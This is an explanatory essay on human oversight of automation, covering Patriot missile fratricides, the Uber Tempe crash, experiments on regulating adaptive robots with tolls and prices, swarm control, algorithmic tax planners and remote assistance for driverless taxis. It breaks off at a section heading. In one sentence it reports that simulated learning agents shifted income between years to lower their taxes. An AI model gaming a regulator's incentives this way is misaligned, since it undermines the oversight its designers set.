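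John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and similar systems, describes two of Patriot's operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The two modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. An operator can also abort a missile in flight, but automatic mode gives the crew few points at which to influence the computer's decision-making before launch.

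Engineers had adapted automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is much more traffic and mistakes are more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to handle each step, so crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Hawley recalls that the Army was overconfident afterward and kept relying on automatic mode.

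False alarms were a serious problem in 2003 because there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles in the air. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations and the computer mistook one in a million for a missile, crews would see two false missiles and nine real ones, so 2 out of 11 missile alarms, or 18%, would be wrong. US batteries actually engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. A crew could therefore be right to trust the computer's classifications in general and still have good reason to doubt a particular alarm.

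### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no answer. The track met all the criteria, so the crew fired, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator.

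The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many contributing causes that a British board of inquiry found. The stored criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the types Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send encrypted queries but lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.

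The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider picture of air traffic. The board thought that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting might have saved the aircraft, but the crew believed a missile was heading for them. They had also been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

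### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could then stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare for a launch, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile, which had its own seeker, found no ballistic missile but locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

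The military's public account describes a deliberate launch. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a summary by US Central Command, which ran the campaign. According to the summary, two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. Because their reports matched, all three became more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

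Central Command did not explain the initial mistake. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a likely cause. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, or ghost tracks. If this was the cause, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because the same interference could have misled both crews.

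The two accounts describe different failures of oversight. According to Central Command, people approved a launch based on bad evidence. According to Hawley, they had added a safeguard without making sure everyone understood how it worked in automatic mode, so an order to prepare caused the system to fire.

### Automation bias and undisciplined automation

The Defense Science Board identified three main shortcomings. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly. Air defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. To address this last problem, the Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

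Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate what he saw as a lack of vigilance and an "absolute trust in automation" among operators. Psychologists call such unwarranted trust automation bias. It can lead to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine has not alerted them, and errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's wrong advice. Firing at the Tornado was an error of commission, although the operators had so little other information that it is hard to say how much bias contributed.

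Hawley traced the problem to what he calls undisciplined automation, in which designers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave operators to handle whatever the machine cannot. Patriot's developers had paid little attention to what these remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, and how to train people for them. They also had not paid enough attention to how reliable the crew and computer would be together. Tests had shown that the computer could misclassify tracks, but upgrades did not fully correct this and operators did not learn about it in training.

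Training also focused on routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever formal authority the crew has. Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in his experience it could mean little more than having somebody at the controls.

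*Machine Failing* puts less weight on training. It argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to reduce the risk substantially, and that the main problem was how the Army bought software. The Army set requirements first and got users' feedback near the end, when changing the basic design was difficult and expensive. Hawley makes the same criticism, but the two shootdowns suggest that training also mattered. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had not practised recognising false alarms, and according to Hawley, the officer in the F/A-18 case misunderstood or forgot the effect of an order. Better training could have addressed both problems, though it could not have supplied the missing air picture.

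### Changes to Patriot after 2003

The Air Force had operational control of Patriot units, and after the second shootdown it required them to get specific authorisation for each engagement, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but getting authorisation could easily take longer than a ballistic missile allowed. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

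Later changes were meant to give crews a better basis for decisions. The Army revised Patriot's software and tested a battalion-level coordination centre to bring more information together before anyone fired. It also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and instructors taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. In Britain, the commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command reviewed the Tornado inquiry and recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit show a warning for every kind of IFF failure.

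These changes did not solve the problem. Hawley reports that in a 2006 test of the new software, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. By 2017 the Army had still not substantially lengthened training, and similar errors recurred when tests departed from the script. Patriot units shot down no more friendly aircraft in the 2003 campaign, but they did not fire again, so this is weak evidence that any of the changes worked.

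### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was on its second lap of a set route in Tempe, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The car was a Volvo sport utility vehicle that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The sequence below comes mainly from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. *Blind Spot*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the crash, adds detail on the last two seconds.

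| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg. The car was travelling at about 45 mph. |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The system changed its classification of her several times and did not predict her path correctly. |
| 1.5 | She was partly in the car's lane. The system planned to steer around her as if she were stationary. |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent. |
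| About 1 | The driver looked back at the road. |
| 0.2 | The system alerted the driver that it was slowing down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The driver began to steer left. |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The system never correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to *Blind Spot*, each time the system changed its label for her, it reset its tracking and lost the record of movement that would have shown her walking into the car's path.

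Two sets of braking functions could have helped but were unavailable. Uber had switched off Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said that Volvo's braking was not compatible with its system at the time. Uber had also designed its own software to leave hard braking to the driver once a crash was unavoidable, even though hard braking might have made the impact less severe.

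The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late for the driver to brake. At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres per second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before braking, and with firm braking of 7 metres per second squared needs another 29 metres to stop. To stop in time, the driver would have had to notice the danger roughly three seconds before impact. The override therefore depended entirely on the driver watching the road continuously and noticing Herzberg without an alert.

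Fortune (2019) reports that the driver was watching a video on a mobile device. In an earlier NTSB report, investigators recorded her statement that she had been monitoring the car's interface and that neither of her phones was in use before the crash. They later concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

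The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine that usually works. This resembles an error of omission, but that term can cover different kinds of inattention. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, and Bainbridge put the limit for effective monitoring at about half an hour. The driver also chose to watch a video, whereas a Patriot operator can lose concentration while trying to stay alert.

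Less than five months earlier, Uber had made such a lapse more dangerous by reducing the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. The NTSB also found that Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and had no adequate measures against complacency. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

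After the crash, Uber let Volvo's warning and emergency braking operate while its own system was driving. It also told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. By the calculation above, four seconds would have been enough to stop the car.

### Who answered for the deaths

In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, but only the driver faced criminal punishment. The NTSB criticized Uber, but the agency does not assign legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports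 in civil suits for damages.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator in such a case a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

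The Tempe case fits this idea only in part. The driver had no say in Uber's braking design, staffing or safety procedures, yet prosecutors charged only her. But she could control whether she watched the road, so her conviction was not simply a case of blaming someone powerless. The idea applies better to the difference between her outcome and Uber's, because Uber's decisions affected every car in its test fleet.

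The Patriot crews did not take the blame in this way. Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody was disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had given the order, for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought a reprimand unwarranted and attributed the recommendation to hindsight. Central Command then announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Clearing the operators did not lead to anyone else being held responsible for the broad criteria, the missing codes or the faults that tests had already revealed.

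A defender of individual responsibility can reply that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors from automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

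This is a good argument for holding the Tempe driver responsible, since putting her phone away was easy and might have saved a life. But her existing legal duties had not been enough, and Uber could have added a second driver or checked on her. The argument is weaker for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The threat of punishment might have made them doubt the computer, but it could not have helped them identify the aircraft. It might also have made them hesitate when a real missile was coming. Pressure on the people who set the criteria and supplied the equipment would have been more useful.

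A driver and a company can also share responsibility, the driver for using a phone and the company for running tests that depended on one person paying constant attention without support.

### When an override counts as a safeguard

An override is a safeguard only if the operator has the time, information and training to use it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had authority and a little time, but lacked important information and practice with false alarms. By Hawley's account, the officer in the F/A-18 case either did not know or did not remember what the order would do. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) recommends that designers make clear whether the person or the computer is responsible for each action. It also recommends testing early whether the tasks left to the operator form a coherent, manageable job.

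The NTSB found that neither the Tempe driver's experience nor her knowledge of the automated system was a factor, and she would probably have had enough time to react if she had been watching. Designers therefore cannot assume that the operator is always attentive when they calculate the time available to intervene. They have to measure how people behave after hours of uneventful monitoring, and provide alerts early enough for someone whose attention has lapsed.

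Where this is impossible, the remedy cannot depend on the operator. A car can brake by itself. A missile system can use narrower criteria that fit the threats actually present, and planners can give friendly aircraft safe return corridors, as the Defense Science Board recommended.

More human control does not always help. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew checking each one may be overwhelmed, and Hawley accepts that near-autonomous operation is necessary in that case. The crew's most useful decision may come earlier, when they judge whether the situation justifies switching to automatic mode.

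## Experiments in which people regulate robots with tolls and prices

In three experiments published in 2017, Shen and colleagues put volunteers in charge of simulated driverless cars or automated flats. Unlike the Patriot crews and the Tempe driver, the volunteers had no override and could influence the cars or flats only by changing tolls or water prices.

Shen and colleagues distinguish this from supervisory control because the volunteers had no override. They also distinguish it from directing a swarm, a group of robots that coordinate by simple rules, like birds in a flock. The operator of a swarm knows those rules, but robots with different owners may run different and more sophisticated programs that the regulator has never seen.

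The experiments varied regulatory power (what the law and the budget allow the regulator to do) and adaptivity (whether the robots learn from experience). An early draft, shown in Shen and colleagues' conference slides, predicted that more regulatory power would generally make robots easier to regulate.

### Study 1: tolls for 300 cars

In the first study, 300 cars drove on a small network of roads between four junctions, A to D. For 25 minutes, each participant tried to get as many cars as possible through D. A map showed every car, the number on each road and the road's capacity. Every toll started at $0.50, and participants could set it from $0 to $0.99. All the cars received each change at once.

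The roads jammed abruptly. With N cars on a road of capacity C, speed was proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(0.25(N − C))) + 0.1

Traffic moved at about 93% of top speed when a road was ten cars under capacity, 55% when it was at capacity, and 16% when it was ten cars over.

Each car chose the destination and route with the highest estimated utility:

u(i, g) = v(g) − c_t(i, g) − c_$(i, g)

Here v(g) is the value to the car of reaching destination g, c_t is the estimated cost of travel time from its current location i, and c_$ is the sum of the tolls on the way. Each unit of travel time cost 0.079. The cars drew new random values for the destinations after every arrival, and C was worth 0.2 more than the others on average. Participants did not know the cars' values or travel costs.

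Suppose a car at A is heading for D, which is worth $1.60 to it. The route through B takes 5 units of time and the route through C takes 6. Each route has two roads with tolls of $0.50.

- Through B: 1.60 − (5 × 0.079) − 1.00 = 0.205
- Through C: 1.60 − (6 × 0.079) − 1.00 = 0.126

The car goes through B. If the regulator raises the toll between B and D by 10 cents, the first figure falls to 0.105 and the car goes through C. The car changes route only if the toll rises by more than 7.9 cents, the cost of the extra unit of time.

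Half the participants regulated simple cars, which estimated travel times as if the roads were empty. If such cars have the same top speed, all those going from A to D switch routes at the same toll. A regulator could raise the toll by 7 cents without any of them changing route, then add one more cent and make them all switch.

The other participants regulated adaptive cars, which updated their estimate of a road's travel time each time they drove it. The new estimate was a weighted average of the old one and the latest trip's time, with weights that differed from car to car. For example, if the road from B to D normally takes 3 units and a car that weights both equally spends 12 units in a jam there, its estimate rises to 7.5. This adds about 36 cents to the cost of the route through B, so the car switches to C without any change in tolls. It keeps the high estimate until it next drives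 that road, so an old jam can affect its choices long after the road has cleared.

Shen and colleagues randomly assigned 48 students and research staff to four groups of 12, with either simple or adaptive cars and either limited or unlimited power over tolls. Participants with unlimited power could change tolls as often and as much as they liked. Those with limited power had a budget for toll changes that started at $0.30 and grew by 0.7 cents per second, for a total of $10.80, so a 10-cent change took about 14 seconds to earn back. For comparison, the researchers also ran each type of car 12 times with fixed tolls and no participant.

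With fixed tolls, adaptive cars did much better than simple ones. Limited power made no difference to adaptive cars, but it raised the throughput of simple cars above that of every other group. Simple cars had lower throughput under unlimited power than under limited power, while adaptive cars had a slight increase that was not statistically significant.

People did worse with unlimited power than with limited power. This surprised the researchers, since anyone with unlimited power could have made the same changes that the budget allowed, so the loss must have come from how people used their power. Those with unlimited power changed tolls far more, and many did not wait for the cars to adjust before making the next change. Shen and colleagues conclude that these participants learned less about the cars, while the budget forced others to stop and observe.

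To test this, they asked people after the game which junction more cars preferred and whether the cars learned. Among people with simple cars, nine of 12 under limited power named the right junction, compared with seven of 12 under unlimited power. Eight of those with limited power knew that the cars did not learn, compared with one of those with unlimited power. The evidence that people understood the cars less well under unlimited power therefore comes mainly from the second question. Among people with adaptive cars, the results for the two levels of power differed by only one person on each question.

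Only one of 12 people correctly answered that the simple cars were not learning, which is worse than guessing. If everyone answered, the other 11 believed the cars were learning, perhaps because they mistook the effects of their own constant toll changes for changes in the cars. But only six of the 12 people with unlimited power over adaptive cars recognised that those cars did learn, so the question was a rough test of understanding at best.

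### Study 2: water prices for eight flats

The second study replaced the cars with eight automated flats that shared a water tank. Devices in each flat scheduled tasks such as laundry and dishwashing for the tenant. Forty participants, ten in each group, set the price of water for six periods a day over 30 simulated days. They tried to maximise the tenants' total utility, again without knowing what each task was worth.

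A task's utility was its value to the tenant minus the cost of the water it used. A wash worth 30 that uses 10 units of water has a utility of 10 when water costs 2 per unit, so the machine runs. At a price of 4, the utility is −10, and a simple device skips the wash.

The tenants wanted 300 units of water a day, but the tank received only 180. It received none in the first and last periods of the day, when the most valuable tasks tended to occur. A good regulator therefore had to discourage less valuable use in the middle of the day to leave enough water for the evening and the next morning.

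Simple devices ran any task with positive utility if there was enough water. Adaptive devices could shift the tenant's whole schedule by up to five periods. They forecast each period's water level as its average on earlier days, and its price as the price in that period the day before. People with limited power could change prices at most three times a day, by one step each time.

For simple devices, as in Study 1, limited power produced more utility over the last five days than either fixed prices or unlimited power. For adaptive devices, both levels of power led to substantially worse results than fixed prices. Shen and colleagues think adaptive devices were harder to understand and therefore harder to influence.

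The way the devices planned suggests how this could happen. If a participant lowers the price for one period today, several flats may move their tasks to that period tomorrow and drain the tank. The participant then raises the price, and the flats move their tasks again a day later. Responding to each shift can keep the system from settling, though the paper does not test whether this was the cause.

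The researchers conclude that limited power over simple robots "produced the best results". Study 1 directly supports this. In Study 2, simple devices under limited power did significantly better than adaptive devices under either level of power. But the paper reports no significant advantage over adaptive devices with fixed prices, so leaving the adaptive flats alone may have worked about as well.

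The published paper also contains statistical misprints. An F-test compares differences between groups with differences within them, and its degrees of freedom depend on the number of groups and people. Study 1 had three levels of power and two of adaptivity, so the first degrees-of-freedom value should be 2 for power and 1 for adaptivity, but Shen and colleagues print them the other way round. For Study 2 they print F(1,54) for power and F(2,66) for the interaction, but the design implies F(2,54) for both. These look like copying errors. In Study 1, the printed p-value for adaptivity, 0.572, fits the correct degrees of freedom and not the printed ones. The other effects are large enough to be significant with either the printed or the correct values.

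### Study 3: a congestion forecast

A forecast might help if people regulate badly because they do not understand the robots. In the third study, another 48 people played the car game with a warning system. It recorded the share of cars choosing each road at each junction and used this to simulate traffic 20 seconds ahead. A road turned yellow if it was forecast to reach 75–100% of its capacity and red if it was forecast to exceed it. The system predicted changes correctly about 80% of the time.

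The warnings made little difference in three of the four groups. Throughput fell significantly in the fourth, which had simple cars and limited power and had done best in Study 1.

| Cars and power | Named the preferred junction: without forecast | With forecast | Knew whether the cars learned: without forecast | With forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, limited | 9 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
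| Simple, unlimited | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Adaptive, limited | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Adaptive, unlimited | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that some participants relied on the warnings instead of learning how the cars behaved. The system showed in red where a jam was coming but not what to do about it. Participants who didn't know, for example, that many cars were heading for C had to guess which toll to change.

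Guessing among the four junctions would produce three correct answers out of 12 on average. Taken alone, the fall from nine to three is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.04), but it is the largest of the eight differences in the table, which makes chance a more plausible explanation. On the second question, slightly more people answered correctly with the forecast (26) than without it (22), so the forecast did not reduce understanding in every respect.

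The comparison also lacked random assignment. Everyone in Study 3 had the forecast, and the people without it were the participants from Study 1, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The forecast was well above 70% reliability, which Wickens and Dixon identified as the approximate minimum for useful automation, but it still seems to have harmed one group. Its reliability mattered less than whether it helped people choose a toll.

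### Three principles, and other explanations

From these results and a simple mathematical model of the regulator, Shen and colleagues draw three principles:

1. Adaptive robots usually require the regulator to spend more time learning how the system behaves.
2. They also usually require more regulatory power, because the regulator learns by intervening.
3. More power tends to reduce the time the regulator spends learning.

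The first two follow from what the regulator has to predict. How simple robots respond depends on the current state of the system, s, and the new intervention, i. For adaptive robots, it also depends on the history of earlier interventions, h. Suppose traffic has ten typical states and the regulator has three possible moves. With simple cars, the regulator has 30 combinations to learn. If adaptive cars also respond to the last two moves, there are nine possible histories and 270 combinations. Each observation also takes longer, because adaptive robots respond first to the intervention and then to one another.

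The third principle is that a regulator with more power has less time to observe, because there are more options to compare and more changes to make. The principles therefore conflict when robots adapt, because the regulator needs more power to learn about them but is likely to learn less by using it. Shen and colleagues suggest that decision support should help people understand the robots, or balance the time they spend observing and intervening. They also suggest that designers limit the complexity of robots' algorithms or make them more transparent. That would be difficult to ask of owners, who profit from adaptive programs. In Study 1, the adaptive cars did much better than the simple ones when nobody regulated them.

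The researchers proposed these principles after seeing the results, so the three studies are not an independent test of them. A simpler explanation is that limits on power reduce the damage a poor regulator can do. A participant in Study 2 who could change prices by only three small steps a day could not make a very large mistake, whether or not the limit encouraged observation. An experiment could separate the two explanations by allowing changes of any size but enforcing a wait between them. Study 3 gives some support to Shen and colleagues' explanation. People with simple cars and limited power had the same toll budget with and without the forecast, so a cap on damage cannot explain why those with the forecast did worse.

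The experiments also leave open how regulation compares with supervisory control. Nobody in any group could override a car or a flat, so we do not know whether an override would have improved the results. The researchers did not measure workload with a scale such as the NASA Task Load Index. They counted toll changes, but a person may be thinking hard while watching without changing anything. They assessed situation awareness only through the two questions after the car games, which could not show what participants noticed or expected during play.

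Participants in the car game were barely accountable for the tolls they set. A list of high scores at the end gave them a reason to do well, but they did not have to explain a toll to the drivers who paid it. A real road authority would have to explain its tolls, and might therefore change them less often than the participants did.

### Neglect benevolence

Shen and colleagues connect the value of waiting to neglect benevolence, an idea from research on robot swarms. Neglect benevolence means that leaving robots alone for a while improves the result, because they need time to settle after a command. It differs from neglect time in the fan-out formula, which is how long an operator can safely ignore a robot.

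Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around an open area to find targets. When an operator gave the swarm a direction, each robot received it with a random error. Every two seconds the robots averaged their direction with that of their neighbours, until connected groups were moving the same way. Each new command brought back the error, and the averaging started again.

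Each operator completed three missions: one without a delay, one with a 10-second delay each way, and one with the same delay and a display that predicted where the robots would be. With the delay, operators waited 20 seconds to see the effect of a command.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
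| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

With the delay, people gave fewer commands and found fewer targets, but the swarm held together better, which Walker and colleagues take as evidence of neglect benevolence. The predictive display removed most of the loss in targets found, though its users still did not find more targets than people who had no delay. The experiment shows that waiting improved the swarm's cohesion, but not that it improved the mission as a whole.

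Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) later proved, in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for calculating the best moment to intervene. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people timing a change in a swarm's formation could learn to approximate the best moment. Displays that showed the robots' progress towards agreement could improve people's performance.

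Such a display might help a road authority more than a congestion warning, since it would show whether the last toll change had finished taking effect. But swarm operators can command their robots, which follow rules that bring them into agreement, while cars with different owners may never settle. Waiting is also risky when a road is about to jam, because a few more cars can slow traffic to a crawl.

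### Algorithms as regulators

Later researchers have given the regulator's job to algorithms, often with taxes in place of tolls. An algorithm does not have to divide its attention as a person does, so these experiments can show whether adaptive agents are hard to regulate even when the regulator's attention is undivided.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a "planner" program to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Four or ten agents gathered stone and wood, traded and built houses, and the planner divided the tax revenue equally among them. Using reinforcement learning, each agent learned to maximise its own utility, while the planner learned to maximise the welfare of the whole group. Each simulation lasted ten tax years of 100 steps, and the planner could change the rates only at the start of a year.

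The planner's taxes did better than no taxes and taxes based on the US federal system. They also outperformed a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. With four agents, they outperformed the formula by 8% on one measure of welfare and by 12% on another, which multiplies equality by productivity. With ten agents, the margins were 2% and 8.6%. The planner achieved these results even though high-income agents learned to move income between years to pay less tax.

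This result partly conflicts with Study 2, where any regulation of adaptive devices did harm. Good rules for adaptive agents can evidently exist, but the planner found them over training runs of up to a billion samples, while participants in Study 1 had 25 minutes. The result does not show that a person could find such rules in time.

Training the agents and the planner at once is difficult because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore exposed the agents to random taxes first, and started training the planner only once they could handle many different tax rates. In an earlier version of the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), the planner's learning rate was also one third of the agents', so it adjusted more slowly.

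*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that which tax performs best in the simulation depends on how the researchers define welfare and on the agents being limited to a fixed list of actions. Real taxpayers can respond in ways that no such list includes.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on waiting. One language model acted as the tax planner, and up to a hundred others acted as workers with different jobs and opinions. The planner could change each tax rate by at most 20 points per tax year, and the researchers varied the number of steps in a tax year. In the table below, the number of tax years is the total number of steps divided by the length of a tax year in steps.

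| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Approximate number of tax years | Share of the best possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

The workers took about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax, so a planner with a year of 8 or 16 steps between actions was judging its taxes too early. Runs with longer years were also longer, which gave the workers more time overall. But the planner with 8-step years did far worse than the one with 256-step years despite having more chances to change taxes, so a lack of chances cannot explain the gap. The paper's text gives the two shortest years as 5 and 10 steps, but its table gives them as 8 and 16.

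Karten and colleagues also found that welfare fell by 7 points when they removed the planner's instruction to explore new taxes, and by 22 points when they removed its instruction to settle on taxes that had worked. This resembles Study 1, where people who kept changing tolls did worse than people who had to stop. Another language-model planner, described in *TaxAgent* (2025), made a simulated economy more equal without much loss of productivity, which again suggests that regulating such agents can help.

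*Data sharing games* (2021) reports more modest success. Two learning agents, a citizen and a company that wanted the citizen's data, could cooperate or exploit each other. A learning regulator taxed both and shared out the revenue. It updated its policy only once every 50 rounds to give the agents time to adapt. Without the regulator, both agents eventually refused to cooperate. A regulator limited to four tax rates only delayed this outcome. One that could choose any rate up to 50% prevented it, but average utility reached only about 3 out of a possible 5.

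More options helped this regulator, a program that could use the finer choice without having less time to observe. The third principle, which might suggest otherwise, concerns a person's limited time. Adding a bonus for mutual cooperation raised utility further. With taxes in place, the agents kept cooperating even after the bonus ended halfway through.

A mathematical result explains why slow changes can work. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) analyse a rule that gradually moves each toll towards the value of the delay a driver causes everyone else. In the earlier example of 60 cars and two roads, each car on the short road delays every car there by a minute, so the total delay it causes, in minutes, is roughly the number of cars on that road.

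With no toll, all 60 cars take the short road, and the rule gives a toll worth 60 minutes. If the authority charges that at once, every car leaves the short road. The rule then gives a toll of zero, and when the authority removes the toll, all the cars come back. If the authority instead moves the toll a tenth of the way toward the rule's figure each time and lets the cars settle, the toll rises to 6, then 10.8, then 14.6, and approaches the best toll, 30 minutes.

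Maheshwari and colleagues prove that their rule reaches the best tolls on road networks if the initial tolls are close enough to the best ones and the rule changes tolls more slowly than drivers adapt. The authority can use the rule without knowing how drivers learn, but it must know how traffic affects travel time and express tolls in terms of the value drivers place on their time. Participants in Study 1 did not know that value.

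A regulator can also reach a good result without waiting for the agents to respond. Maheshwari and colleagues cite several methods in which incentives change as fast as the agents do. One relies on knowing how the agents update their choices, and another requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. A regulator with good information about the machines may therefore be able to act quickly, but one that has to learn from their behaviour should give them time to respond.

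## Remote assistants who advise driverless taxis but do not drive them

Remote assistants at driverless taxi companies have more control over individual vehicles than a road authority, which sets tolls but never deals with a single car, and less than a drone operator, who can redirect any vehicle in the group. They deal with one car at a time and can affect what it does next, but usually only by answering a question the car has sent. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, led the work on the industry's guidance for this job. Under that guidance, remote assistance means information or advice from a distance, and the vehicle's own system alone determines how to carry it out safely.

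### How a car gets an answer

Waymo's cars send a question when they meet something ambiguous. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones are supposed to close.
2. Waymo's system passes it to a free assistant who has a certificate for that type of question.
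3. The assistant looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The assistant can also rewind the video.
4. The assistant answers the question, marks a lane as closed, or proposes a lane or path.
5. The car's software compares the answer with what its sensors show at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The assistant returns to a shared pool and waits for the next question, which may come from any car.

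A Waymo car's software keeps working on a problem while it waits for a remote assistant's answer. In February 2026 Waymo told Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who was investigating remote assistance, that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before one arrives. A car may also delay following the advice. In a video Waymo cites as an example, a car waits to take a proposed path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

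Assistants do not watch a particular car between its requests for help. This spares them the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not keep up, but it also means they depend on the car's software to detect its own uncertainty. If the software misreads a scene with high confidence, it is unlikely to request help.

A smaller group of senior assistants in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, police and towing. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo taxi hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the curb.

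### Transmission delay and remote driving

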